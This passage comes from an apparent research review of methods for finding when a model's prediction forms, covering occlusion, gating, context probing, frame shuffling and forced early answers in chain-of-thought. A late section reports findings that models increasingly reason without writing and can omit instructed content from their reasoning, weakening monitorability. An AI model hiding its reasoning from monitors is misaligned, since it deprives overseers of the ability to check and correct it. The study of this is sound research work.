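Their second experiment therefore took place on a court. The participants, 15 skilled players and 14 novices, tried to return real serves of about 80 to 100 km/h while wearing glasses that could turn opaque within 3 ms. Earmuffs kept them from hearing the stroke. Their final direction of movement counted as their prediction.

An experimenter switched the glasses by hand, which made the timing less exact than on film. Farrow and colleagues lengthened the window to 500 ms and used video afterwards to sort each serve into the right condition. Only nine skilled players and seven novices had enough usable serves in every condition for the main analysis. These were their results:

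| Vision ended (approximately) | Continuous view | Moving window |
|---|---|---|
| 600 ms before contact | 56.4% | 44.4% |
| 300 ms before contact | 44.6% | 51.5% |
| At contact | 59.0% | 57.6% |
| After contact | 86.9% | 93.5% |

With both methods, accuracy rose from 300 ms before contact onwards, as it did on film. Skilled players predicted more accurately when they saw the last 300 ms before contact, while novices did not reliably beat chance until they had seen some of the ball's flight.

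Before that, from 600 to 300 ms before contact, accuracy fell with the continuous view but rose with the window. Farrow and colleagues point out that other work had found a similar fall, and suggest that something in the ball toss misleads players at this stage. Since the window produced no fall, they think the deception may build on events from before the window opened. The study had 16 players, its timing was imprecise, and several averages were below 50 per cent, so the fall is better treated as a lead for another study than as a finding.

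Baker, Farrow and colleagues (2009), in *The influence of processing time on expert anticipation*, repeated the comparison with field-hockey goalkeepers, who watched video of drag flicks from penalty corners and predicted their direction. Progressive cut-offs and a moving window again led to similar conclusions about when the goalkeepers picked up information. In sport, viewing time does not seem to explain the main rises in accuracy, but whether this holds for models has to be tested separately.

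### What else changes when a model's input gets shorter

Shortening a model's input changes at least three things besides the content. The new length may have been rare in training. If the cut removes the beginning, everything left may move to a new position, and many models use position as information. The model also does less computation. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, calculates intermediate results for every token and can use them when processing later tokens.

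*See It Before You Grab It* (2025) shows that a network can predict poorly just because its test clips stop at a different point from its training clips. Its networks predict events in basketball from video that stops 0.5 to 2.0 seconds beforehand. A network trained on clips that stopped 1 second before the event predicted poorly from clips that stopped 0.5 seconds before it, even though it had learned the harder task. The study therefore trained a separate network for each cut-off, so its results, like the penalty-kick scores of Ranasinghe and Ranasinghe, do not show when any one network forms its prediction.

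To study a single network, experimenters can hold some of these properties constant while they remove content:

| Change to the input | What stays the same | What may still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Move a window of fixed length | Length and amount of computation | Earlier context is missing, and positions may shift |
| Replace the removed stretch with neutral padding | Length, positions and amount of computation | The model may react to the padding |
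| Keep the full input but block attention to part of it | Positions | The model has fewer intermediate results to draw on |
| Repeat one frame for the whole clip | Length and amount of computation | Real video rarely stands still |

*Temporal Preservation over Processing* (2026), a study of networks that detect objects in video, uses padding, replacing chosen frames with a constant average value so that the clip keeps its length. One test keeps only the last frame to measure how well the network does without earlier evidence. This works only if the network treats an average-coloured frame as empty. If such frames are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the network was trained on, the score may fall for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence.

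No single remedy removes every confound, so it makes sense to use two or three with different weaknesses. If the score rises at the same cut-off with plain truncation, padding and a moving window, the content added there is the likely cause. If it rises only with plain truncation, the experimenter should suspect the input's length.

A length-matched control tests that suspicion. Suppose a model predicts serves better when its clips end 300 ms later. The experimenter can keep the original cut-off and instead add 300 ms at the start, while the server is still bouncing the ball. If this helps just as much, the gain came from the added length and not from anything in the stroke.

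A moving window can also miss a cue that matters. If a racket movement means "left" after one kind of toss and "right" after another, the movement will look useless in a window that shows only the racket. Jalali and colleagues instead opened their windows at random moments, a method described in its own section below.

### Recognising a spoken word

Speech researchers call this method gating. Grosjean (1980), in *Spoken word recognition processes and the gating paradigm*, played 24 students the first 30 ms of a recorded noun, then the first 60 ms, then the first 90, and so on to the end of the word. After each step, the students wrote down their guess at the word and rated how sure they were. One group of eight heard the 48 nouns alone, another heard them after a short phrase, and a third heard them after a longer sentence.

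Grosjean's measure was the isolation point, where a listener first gives the right word and does not change it afterwards. This is stricter than a commitment point, since a listener can also commit to a wrong word. Listeners who never settled on the right word received the word's full duration as their score, so the averages understate how long the hardest words would have taken to identify.

| What came before the word | Average isolation time | Share of the word heard |
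|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 333 ms | 83% |
| Short phrase | 245 ms | 60% |
| Longer sentence | 153 ms | 37% |

The word was the same in each case, so the moment of recognition depended on what listeners already knew. After "Because of her problem, the person saw a", all eight listeners identified "doctor" from the first 30 ms of a 346 ms word, so they can't have recognised it from the sound alone. An experimenter studying a model should therefore include a cut just before the stretch of interest begins. Grosjean did something similar when preparing the material, by asking other people to fill in the missing nouns. Even with the longer sentence, their typical guess was a related word or near-synonym rather than the noun itself.

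Listeners identified the word before they were confident about it. Those who had heard a short phrase isolated the word at 245 ms, but only at 312 ms were they as confident as listeners without context had been at their own isolation point. With the longer sentence, the times were 153 and 229 ms. In a model, the margin can also keep growing after the answer stops changing, so reporting only the commitment point leaves out part of the process.

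Gating has a counterpart for neural networks that process speech. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (2025) gave a network called HuBERT only a window of sound around a chosen moment and varied the window's width. HuBERT needed about 2.0 seconds on either side, in recordings that averaged 7.8 seconds. The study measured this by how much the network's internal values changed and by how often a simple classifier, trained on those values, named the wrong speech sound. Deeper layers depended on more of the surrounding sound by the first measure, but the trend was less clear by the second.

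### How far back a language model looks

A language model predicts the next token, so removing the end of a text changes which token the model has to predict. Experimenters can instead remove the beginning, which keeps the target token the same, and test how much of the preceding text the model needs to predict it.

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, gave a model only the token before the one to be predicted, then the last two tokens, and so on up to 1,023. They argued that starting in the middle of a document is fair because such models are trained on chunks of text that begin at arbitrary places. A model trained on whole documents might need further training before the test would be valid.

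At each length *c*, they compared the model's probabilities with those it gave for the longest context, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*c*) = sum over all tokens *i* of *p*_full(*i*) × log[*p*_full(*i*) / *p*_c(*i*)]

*D* is zero when the shorter context gives exactly the same probabilities as the longest one, and grows as they move apart. The importance score of a token in the context is the amount by which *D* falls when that token comes into view:

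importance of a token = *D*(context starting just after it) − *D*(context starting with it)

For example, suppose the full context gives "birds" a probability of 0.8. If a short context gives it only 0.1, *D* is about 1.36 (treating all other words as one token and using natural logarithms). If adding one more token raises the probability to 0.5, *D* falls to about 0.19, so the new token scores 1.17.

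Their example is a passage from a Harry Potter book in which a woman is "mortally afraid of birds". "Owl" and "swoop", several lines earlier, caused some of the largest falls. But a token's score depends on all the text after it. If the text mentions an owl twice, the later mention may get most of the credit because it comes into view first. The scores are therefore useful for finding distant information that nearer text does not repeat, but they are a poor way to rank words that give the same information.

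Cífka and Liutkus ran the test on eight English documents with three models, the largest of which was GPT-J, with 6.1 billion weights. Most of the improvement in prediction came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. Names were the hardest words to predict with little context, but the model kept improving on them as the context grew, and beyond 162 tokens it predicted them better than common nouns.

In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on newer models with 7 to 8 billion weights and texts of up to 7,000 tokens. They looked for the shortest stretch of recent text from which the model ranked the right token first, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. They left the full text in place and blocked the model's attention to the earlier part, so that the tokens' positions didn't shift. For 75 to 80 per cent of the sequences from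 long documents, the last 96 tokens were enough.

This figure applies only to tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text, which probably leaves out many of the hard cases. The rule also stops at the first success and, unlike Grosjean's isolation point, does not require the answer to remain correct as more text is added. When Vakilian and colleagues required all the model's probabilities to stay close to those from the full text, more of the sequences needed a long context.

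The last 96 tokens may be enough to predict a word even if the model also uses earlier text that supplies the same information. The result therefore doesn't show that models ignore the earlier text. To test that, an experimenter would change the earlier text, keep the last 96 tokens and check whether the prediction changes.

### Removing and shuffling video frames

Video allows the experimenter to stop the clip, drop frames from the middle or change their order. *Moment-Video* (2026) tests models on questions about brief events, and compares the effect of shuffling all the frames with that of removing the frames that show the event. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

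| Model family | All frames shuffled (1,000 questions) | Event removed (300 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −7.90 | −15.00 |
| Intern | −2.40 | −7.67 |
| Gemma | −5.20 | −10.67 |

Performance dropped more for all three models when the event was missing than when the frames were out of order. The two columns come from different sets of questions, so the sizes of the drops are only roughly comparable. Removing the event also reduces the number of frames, and removing the same number from elsewhere in the clip would show how much that matters by itself.

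The effect of shuffling varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Shuffling cut the Qwen model's accuracy on counting questions from 21.4 to 11.0 per cent, since it's hard to tell one long event from several short ones when the frames are out of order. On questions that depend on whether an event is visible at all, its accuracy hardly changed (28.9 and 29.6 per cent). A model may therefore rely on frame order for one question but not for another about the same video.

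Shuffling the pictures may not remove all information about their order, because some models also receive a timestamp with each frame and position codes that mark where it belongs. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) therefore varies the pictures, timestamps and position codes separately. It also splits the score into parts. The gain from having several frames is accuracy on the full video minus accuracy on a single repeated frame, and the gain from their order is accuracy on the full video minus accuracy on shuffled frames. The single frame keeps its timestamp because some models work poorly on a frame without one.

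When shuffling has no effect, the experimenter still has to check that the model's original score was high enough to fall. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling barely lowered the scores of a range of video models, and concludes that they treat a video as an unordered bag of frames. Video-LLaVA's average score over 11 emotions fell only from 0.087 to 0.081, but it had scored zero on seven of the 11 before shuffling, as GPT-2 small did on Huang's sums. A single frame may also be enough to recognise many expressions, in which case even a model that can follow the order of frames would rarely need to do so.

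### Following a cue through the layers of a network

A still image has no earlier or later part to cut, because the network receives it all at once. The network still processes the image in layers, each working on the previous layer's output, so an experimenter can test up to which layer a cue still has an effect from its original position.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, take an image and a copy without the cue, and run both through the same classifier. They then go through the layers one at a time:

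1. Run the original image as far as the chosen layer.
2. At the positions that correspond to the cue, replace the internal values with those from the cue-free copy.
3. Let the network finish, and record its score for the class it originally predicted.

The result is a number that they call withdrawability:

*W*(layer) = (score for original − score after swap) / (score for original − score for cue-free copy)

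Suppose the original image scores 8 and the cue-free copy scores 5. If a swap at an early layer brings the score down to 5.6, *W* is 2.4 / 3, or 0.8, so the swap has undone most of the cue's effect. If a swap at a late layer brings the score down only to 7.7, *W* is 0.1. The cue still affects the answer, but replacing the values at its original position now removes little of that effect. Wang and Lu call this lock-in, and say it begins at the first of three successive layers at which *W* is 0.2 or less.

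The experiments used two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and two sets of composite images. Waterbirds contains birds pasted onto land or water, and in the training images 95 per cent of the birds have the background that matches their type. UrbanCars combines cars with backgrounds and an additional object in the same way. Lock-in occurred for 86 to 93 per cent of the image-cue pairs, depending on the network and image set. The median onset was 57 to 66 per cent of the way through the network.

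Wang and Lu also measured what share of the internal difference between the two images remained at the cue's position. Among pairs with both a clear decline in this share and a lock-in, the decline came first in 80 to 89 per cent. In those pairs, the cue's influence had begun to spread to other positions while a swap at the original position could still undo most of it.

Several controls support the finding. Swaps at random positions, or with values from an image with the same type of background, did not produce the same pattern. Enlarging the swapped area moved lock-in to later layers but did not eliminate it. Two ways of choosing the replacement background gave lock-in depths with a rank correlation of 0.79 across images and a median difference per image of 11 per cent of the network's depth. The typical depth is therefore fairly stable, but the depth for a single image depends a good deal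 on the size of the swapped area and the choice of replacement background.

Lock-in is also weaker evidence about the network's decision than the name suggests. In the vision transformer, each position holds information about one patch of the image, and an extra position, the class token, collects what the network needs for its answer. In the standard design, the network reads its answer from that token alone. Wang and Lu never swap the class token, so a swap at the very last layer can't have any effect, whatever the network has done with the cue, and the method guarantees some lock-in. The ResNet results are harder to explain this way, because that network averages over all positions before it answers, and a late swap could still change the average.

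The percentages cover only cases in which removing the cue lowered the score by at least 0.5, so they do not show how often networks rely on backgrounds. In Waterbirds, the "cue-free" copy has a background of the opposite type, so a bird on water is shown on land. The drop in its score may therefore come from both losing the water background and adding a land background, which is a cue for the opposite class.

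## Forcing an answer partway through a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. Like the film of a tennis serve, this text runs in a fixed order, so an experimenter can cut it short and ask for the answer early. Unlike a tennis player, who watches someone else's movement, the model answers from text it wrote itself.

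### The procedure

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the test, which they called early answering. With current models it works like this:

1. Ask the model a question and save its complete reasoning.
2. Split the reasoning into steps, usually sentences.
3. Keep the question and the reasoning up to a chosen step, and delete the rest.
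4. Close the reasoning block with the marker that the model itself would use.
5. Add the beginning of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", so that the model has to complete it.
6. Record this forced answer and, where possible, the probabilities of the alternatives.
7. Repeat for every step, and once with no reasoning at all.

The run with no reasoning shows how well the model does from the question alone, so it is the baseline for every later cut. If the model gives the same answer in this run as after its full reasoning, the reasoning may have contributed nothing to that answer.

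Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote only about four sentences of reasoning per question. For each set, they plotted the share of forced answers that matched the final answer against the share of the reasoning the model had seen, and measured the area above the curve. The area is zero if every forced answer matches the final one.

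It was 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 0.02 for the easiest school science questions. The complete reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on each of three sets of science questions.

Reasoning can change answers without improving them. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, had the second-largest area (0.26), but reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one point. Reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a text, yet the area was the same as for a set of exam questions on which reasoning raised accuracy by 3.8 points.

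Cutting the reasoning also leaves the model with less text to compute over, which is the viewing-time confound from the previous section. Lanham and colleagues checked for this by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots of various lengths. The dots did not improve accuracy, so for this model the benefit came from the content of the reasoning. When they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there, the eight sets ranked in almost the same order as with early answering.

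They also compared models of different sizes by measuring how often each model's answer with full reasoning differed from its answer with none. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of the largest model. On sums, where they could control the difficulty, answers changed less often when the sums were easier or the model was larger.

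*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) suggests that the effect of size may occur because a larger model already holds in its weights the knowledge that the reasoning spells out. An unchanged answer would then show that the model did not need the text for this question, but the text could still accurately explain why the answer is right.

### Following the answer from step to step

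Newer models often write more than a thousand tokens of reasoning, and their forced answers can change many times along the way. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, call the sequence of forced answers an answer trajectory. With *A*₀ for the answer before any reasoning and *A*ᵢ for the answer after step *i*, they define four measures:

- **Last switch:** the largest *i* for which *A*ᵢ and *A*ᵢ₊₁ differ. If the answer never changes, they set it to −1.
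- **Number of switches:** how many times *A*ᵢ and *A*ᵢ₊₁ differ.
- **Brief flips:** how many times the answer changes and then returns to what it was after at most three steps.
- **Hold-for-*k*:** a smoothing rule that accepts a new answer only once it has appeared *k* times in a row. Until then, the previous accepted answer stands.

Here is an invented example with 11 steps and a rule that requires three matching answers in a row:

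| Steps seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | B | C | B | A | A | A | A | D | A | A | A |
| Smoothed answer | B | B | B | B | B | B | A | A | A | A | A | A |

The forced answer switches five times, including brief flips to C at step 2 and to D at step 8. The last switch is at step 8, because the answers at steps 8 and 9 differ, so the commitment point is step 9. After smoothing, only the change from B to A remains, and the commitment point moves earlier, to step 6. If every step has 50 tokens, the model wrote 100 tokens after the last switch without smoothing and 250 with it.

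Smoothing removes noise, but it can also remove real changes. In the example, the model first gives A at step 4, and the rule accepts it two steps later. If the forced answer had instead moved to D at step 10 and stayed there, the rule would never have accepted D, even though D would have been the model's final answer. Reporting both the smoothed and unsmoothed versions is therefore worthwhile.

### How often the answer changes

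Datta and colleagues applied these measures to several open models. For Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, they report that the answer changed in only 32 per cent of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last switch. The smoothed results for the four kinds of task are very different from one another:

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Answer changed at least once | Average number of switches | Tokens after the last switch |
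|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 0.61 | 867 |
| Maths problems with a numeric answer | 76.5% | 1.64 | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 0.41 | 107 |
| Choosing a software tool | 1.2% | 0.02 | 856 |

The 32 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. A study with more maths problems and fewer tool choices would have reported a much higher percentage.

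The 760-token figure needs similar care. It matches the plain average of the last column, in which tool choice counts as much as any other task, but the tool-choice figure must come only from the queries in which the answer changed, about 12 of 1,000. If it included the others, all their reasoning would count as coming after the decision, and the average share of reasoning after the decision would be close to 100 per cent instead of the 57 per cent the paper gives. Without smoothing, the average over the four tasks is about 550 tokens.

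The reasoning can matter even where most answers never change. On multiple-choice questions, the unsmoothed answer stayed the same throughout in 59 per cent of cases, but removing all the reasoning still lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 60.3 points on the maths problems.

Datta and colleagues also tried to stop the reasoning once it was no longer needed. They used a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations (the internal values it calculates while running) as input, to predict whether the model's current answer would match its final one. On both multiple-choice and maths questions, stopping when the probe's confidence score was high enough saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Stopping multiple-choice reasoning at random points saved a similar number of tokens but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Much of the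 later text was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer right, provided that there was a way to identify it.

An answer that stays the same throughout the reasoning may still be a guess. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, only 5.2 per cent of the final answers were right, but 39.2 per cent of the unsmoothed trajectories never changed. So in at least 34 per cent of queries, the model gave the same wrong answer from beginning to end.

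### Comparing forced answers with the model's activations

A forced answer comes from interrupting the model. A probe can look for the same answer without interrupting it, so the two methods can check each other. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its reasoning:

- a probe that reads the activations up to that point;
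- a forced answer;
- another language model that reads only the text, and says which answer the text has settled on, if any.

The experiments tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the exam questions in MMLU, mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve.

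On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, while the outside reader could do so only later in the reasoning. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted the final answer with more than 90 per cent confidence before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, but the model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first favoured an answer that fits Python 2, then changed its prediction at about the point where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

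To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues plotted each method's accuracy against the share of the reasoning seen so far and smoothed the curves. In each successive 5 per cent of the reasoning, they took the difference between the slopes of two curves, then averaged these differences:

gap measure = average of |slope of probe's accuracy − slope of reader's accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises in a straight line from 0.85 to 0.95 over the whole text, and the reader's rises from 0.35 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, so the measure is their difference, 0.50. If both accuracies rise by 0.60, the measure is zero, even if the probe is 20 percentage points more accurate throughout.

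| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, the probe's accuracy and the reader's rose at nearly the same rate. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine reasoning, in which the model works out the answer as it writes. They call the MMLU pattern performative. However, the probe and forced answers were still somewhat ahead of the reader on GPQA-Diamond, and comparing their rates of improvement does not capture this lead. Only the reader could decline to name an answer, which may account for some of its delay.

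Probes and forced answers agree on the main contrast, so the answer prompt is less likely to have produced it. They agree less for smaller models. In versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, forced answers fell further behind the probe as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the prompt may be unlike anything these models would write themselves. If so, forced answers could place the commitment point too late.

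A probe can show that the activations contain information about the final answer, but not that the model relies on it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) cites an experiment by Cox and co-workers that tested reliance by changing the activations before the reasoning began, which flipped more than half of the answers.

Jo's study shows how a model's early leaning can differ from its final answer. Qwen3-8B had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is right, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo used another language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read which answer Qwen3-8B was leaning towards just before it committed to one in writing. In five of six runs that ended with "drive", the reading was "walk". Six runs are very few, but if the result holds up, the reasoning in those five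 runs overturned an answer that was already detectable in the model's activations.

### The step at which confidence jumps

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured confidence as well as the answer itself, recording the probability of the most likely answer after each sentence. They looked for the sentence that raised this probability most, and called it the commitment boundary:

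boundary = the step *i* with the largest *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

In 3,119 reasoning texts by GPT-OSS-20B, the largest single-sentence gain in probability was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. For example, if the largest gain were 0.60, the second largest would typically be about 0.13. Confidence tends to rise in one jump, which averaging over many texts would hide.

Before the jump, the model sometimes gave other answers with high confidence. Texts with these temporary answers were more than twice as long as texts without them (688 tokens versus 306). When GPT-OSS-20B solved the same maths problem several times, its temporary answers overlapped considerably between attempts, which would be unlikely if they were random reactions to the answer prompt.

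The position of the jump depended mainly on the model family. Gemma 4 usually reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68 per cent. The text after the jump was often full of doubts and re-checking, but the model's confidence stayed high.

Scalena and colleagues then tested whether the text before the boundary mattered more than the text after it. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition maths problems, they changed a share of the numbers by up to five in either direction and forced an answer again:

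| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, numbers before the boundary | Answer unchanged, numbers after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

This goes beyond truncation, because it changes the evidence and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. But the two conditions differ in more than where the errors are. When Scalena and colleagues put errors before the boundary, they deleted everything after it, so the model had no later text in which to find a correct value. When they put errors after the boundary, they kept the complete reasoning, including the intact first part. This may explain some of the difference in results. The model also does not simply ignore the later text, since 28 per cent of answers changed when half of the later numbers were changed.

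### Task difficulty or model family?

Boppana and colleagues conclude that early commitment depends on question difficulty. Scalena and colleagues find that the model family has a stronger effect. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, partly because the two studies kept different reasoning texts.

Scalena and colleagues dropped every text in which the model was already right without reasoning. They also required the reasoning to raise the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. These rules exclude almost every text whose answer never changed. The first rule removes those with a right answer, and the second removes nearly all the others, because the probability of the correct answer is unlikely to rise that much while the model keeps a wrong one. Texts with unchanged answers make up more than half of Datta and colleagues' multiple-choice data for Qwen3-4B. The filter makes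 sense for studying how reasoning produces an answer, but the results can't show how often a model has its answer before it starts reasoning.

Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, selected questions in nearly the opposite way, keeping only image questions that the model had answered wrongly. They found that 33.8 per cent of these errors were in place by the middle of the reasoning. To count as in place, the wrong option only had to rank first at one of five cuts and stay first. On average, after a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option led the right one by 0.285 to 0.266. Scalena and colleagues would not count such a small lead as commitment.

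| Study | Texts kept | What the study looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | All queries, but only maths answers that fit in one token | Last change of the forced answer |
| Boppana and colleagues | All test questions | Probe's accuracy rising at a different rate from the reader's |
| Scalena and colleagues | Only those where reasoning clearly helped | Largest single gain in confidence |
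| Pan and colleagues | Only wrong answers | First of five cuts after which the same wrong option stays on top |

The cleanest evidence that difficulty matters comes from the sums in Lanham and colleagues' study, because the same model answered easier and harder versions of one task in one format. Boppana and colleagues' comparison is also fairly clean, since both sets of questions have four options. In Datta and colleagues' data, tasks differ in format as well as difficulty. Format can affect the results because a model that guesses among four options will often give the same answer twice by chance, while one that guesses a number rarely will.

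With that reservation, their data suggest that the task largely determines whether the answer changes at all. After smoothing, the answer never changed in 59 to 73 per cent of multiple-choice questions across six models and settings, and in 13 to 38 per cent of maths problems. Search queries are an exception, with the share ranging from 63 per cent for Qwen3-4B to almost 100 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B.

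The choice of model matters more for how long the text continues after the answer has settled, though this can also vary within one model. Datta and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at medium and high reasoning effort, using the same weights. On maths problems with at least one smoothed switch, 28 per cent of the reasoning came after the last switch at medium effort and 52 per cent at high effort. Some of the difference between Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS-20B may likewise reflect how much each model checks its work. An experimenter could separate this checking from how soon each model settles on an answer by reporting the number of tokens before the commitment point as well as its relative position.

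Difficulty does not fully explain Boppana and colleagues' results, since the gap measure on the same GPQA-Diamond questions was 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS-120B.

The answer prompt is harder to assess. Lanham and colleagues asked for an answer in a new message, Datta and colleagues supplied the opening of a formatted answer, and Scalena and colleagues used a concluding sentence. The studies also used different models and questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the prompt.

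In Jo's study, which used a related method, the wording of the question changed the result. Jo first checked whether the activation reader could name an answer that Qwen3-8B was already writing. Given the same activations, it did so in 2 of 16 runs when asked what answer the model was going to give, and in 11 of 16 when asked whether the model would say walk or drive. Experiments that force answers can check for this effect by running several prompts on the same reasoning texts and measuring how far the commitment point moves. Each prompt should also reproduce the model's own answer when the reasoning is complete.

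### What a forced answer can show

A forced answer shows what answer the model can give when its reasoning is stopped at that point, but that answer may not have been settled before the interruption. A student interrupted halfway through an exam question can often name the most likely option, and may be right, before they finish working it out. Grosjean's listeners likewise identified words before they were confident of them.

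The prompt also affects the measurement. The model processes the closing marker and the answer prompt before it answers, and it can combine earlier information while doing so. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt pushes the model to commit to an answer it might otherwise have kept considering. Recording the margin alongside the answer helps with this problem.

Text after the commitment point may still have a purpose. If someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total, the second count was still useful because it could have caught a mistake in the first. A model's re-checking could likewise leave most answers unchanged and correct a few. Such checks would appear useless if we looked only at texts in which the answer did not change. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text has no function.

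This is one reason estimates of early commitment vary so much between methods. The low end is Garcia's figure of under 5 per cent, from a study covered in a later section. It is safer to report the last switch as a change in the forced answer, and to call it a decision only when other evidence supports that.

### When models need less written reasoning

The method is easiest to interpret when the model can't solve the problem without writing out its reasoning, which is becoming less common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

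One test used maths problems and allowed no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way.

If a model can solve a problem from the question alone, the score for its forced answers will already be high at the first cut and will stay flat at later ones. Cutting the reasoning then reveals little about how the model solves harder problems. Experimenters therefore need questions that the model usually gets wrong without written reasoning, and they have to choose them again for each new model.

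A model's ability to reason without writing also complicates the later cuts. Suppose a model answers correctly after three of ten steps. Those steps may have contained what it needed, or it may have worked out the other seven without writing them down. Its score when given only the question only partly distinguishes these cases, since the first three steps could make the rest easy enough to do silently. Lanham and colleagues' test with rows of dots also needs repeating on newer models, which might use the extra computation that theirs did not.

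Comparing the probe with an outside reader can also mislead if the model leaves things out of its written reasoning. The reader will then fall further behind the probe, even if the answer forms no earlier. When AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because these tests used explicit instructions, they do not show how often models omit things unprompted.

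A model that can answer without its written reasoning may still use that reasoning when it is available, as with the distant context in the previous section. Testing this requires changing the content of the reasoning, as Scalena and colleagues did with the numbers.

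## Finding which parts matter by hiding them or showing them alone

Cutting an input short shows when a prediction forms, but not which of the visible parts it rests on. A tennis server's legs, arm and racket all move within the same few hundred milliseconds. To tell such cues apart, the experimenter can hide one part and keep everything else, or show one part and hide everything else. With *f*(*x*) for the model's score on the full input *x*, and *p* for the part in question, the two measurements are:

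removal effect of *p* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *p* replaced)

isolation effect of *p* = *f*(*x* with everything except *p* replaced)

The formulas say "replaced" because something has to fill the gap, and the next section deals with what that should be.

Suppose a classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 for a whole photograph, 0.60 when a mask covers the cow's head, and 0.70 when only the head is visible. The head's removal effect is the drop of 0.35, and its isolation effect is 0.70. Interpreting the isolation effect requires comparing it with the score for a fully hidden picture. If the classifier gives "cow" 0.02 for a blank image, showing the head raises the probability by 0.68, but if it gives 0.65, the head adds only 0.05.

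### Choosing the unit

A part can be a square patch of pixels, an object, a joint, a word, a phrase or a whole document. Patches require no prior knowledge, so they are useful when the experimenter doesn't yet suspect any particular cue. Objects and joints correspond better to cues that people can name, but someone has to outline them first.

A large patch can make a cue look bigger on the resulting map than it is. Suppose a classifier relies on a logo 8 pixels wide, and any patch that touches the logo destroys its effect. A square patch 32 pixels wide touches the logo from 39 different horizontal positions, so moving it one pixel at a time produces a band 39 pixels wide on the map. A patch 8 pixels wide produces a band of 15 pixels.

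Small squares have the opposite weakness. If the classifier recognises a bus as long as half of it is visible, a square that covers a tenth of the bus will have no effect wherever it is placed, and the map will be blank even though the classifier relies only on the bus.

The stride, or how far the square moves between runs, limits how precisely the map can locate a cue. A stride longer than the square leaves strips that no mask covers. A reasonable check is to repeat the experiment with squares of two or three sizes and see which findings remain.

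### When either cue is enough, and when both are needed

Some results depend on how the model combines its cues, whatever unit is hidden or shown. Let cues *a* and *b* each equal 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. A model that answers correctly when either cue is visible has a score of *a* + *b* − *ab*, while one that answers correctly only when both are visible has a score of *ab*.

| | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
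|---|---|---|
| Score with both visible | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only *a* visible | 1 | 0 |
| Score with neither visible | 0 | 0 |
| Removal effect of *a* | 0 | 1 |
| Isolation effect of *a* | 1 | 0 |
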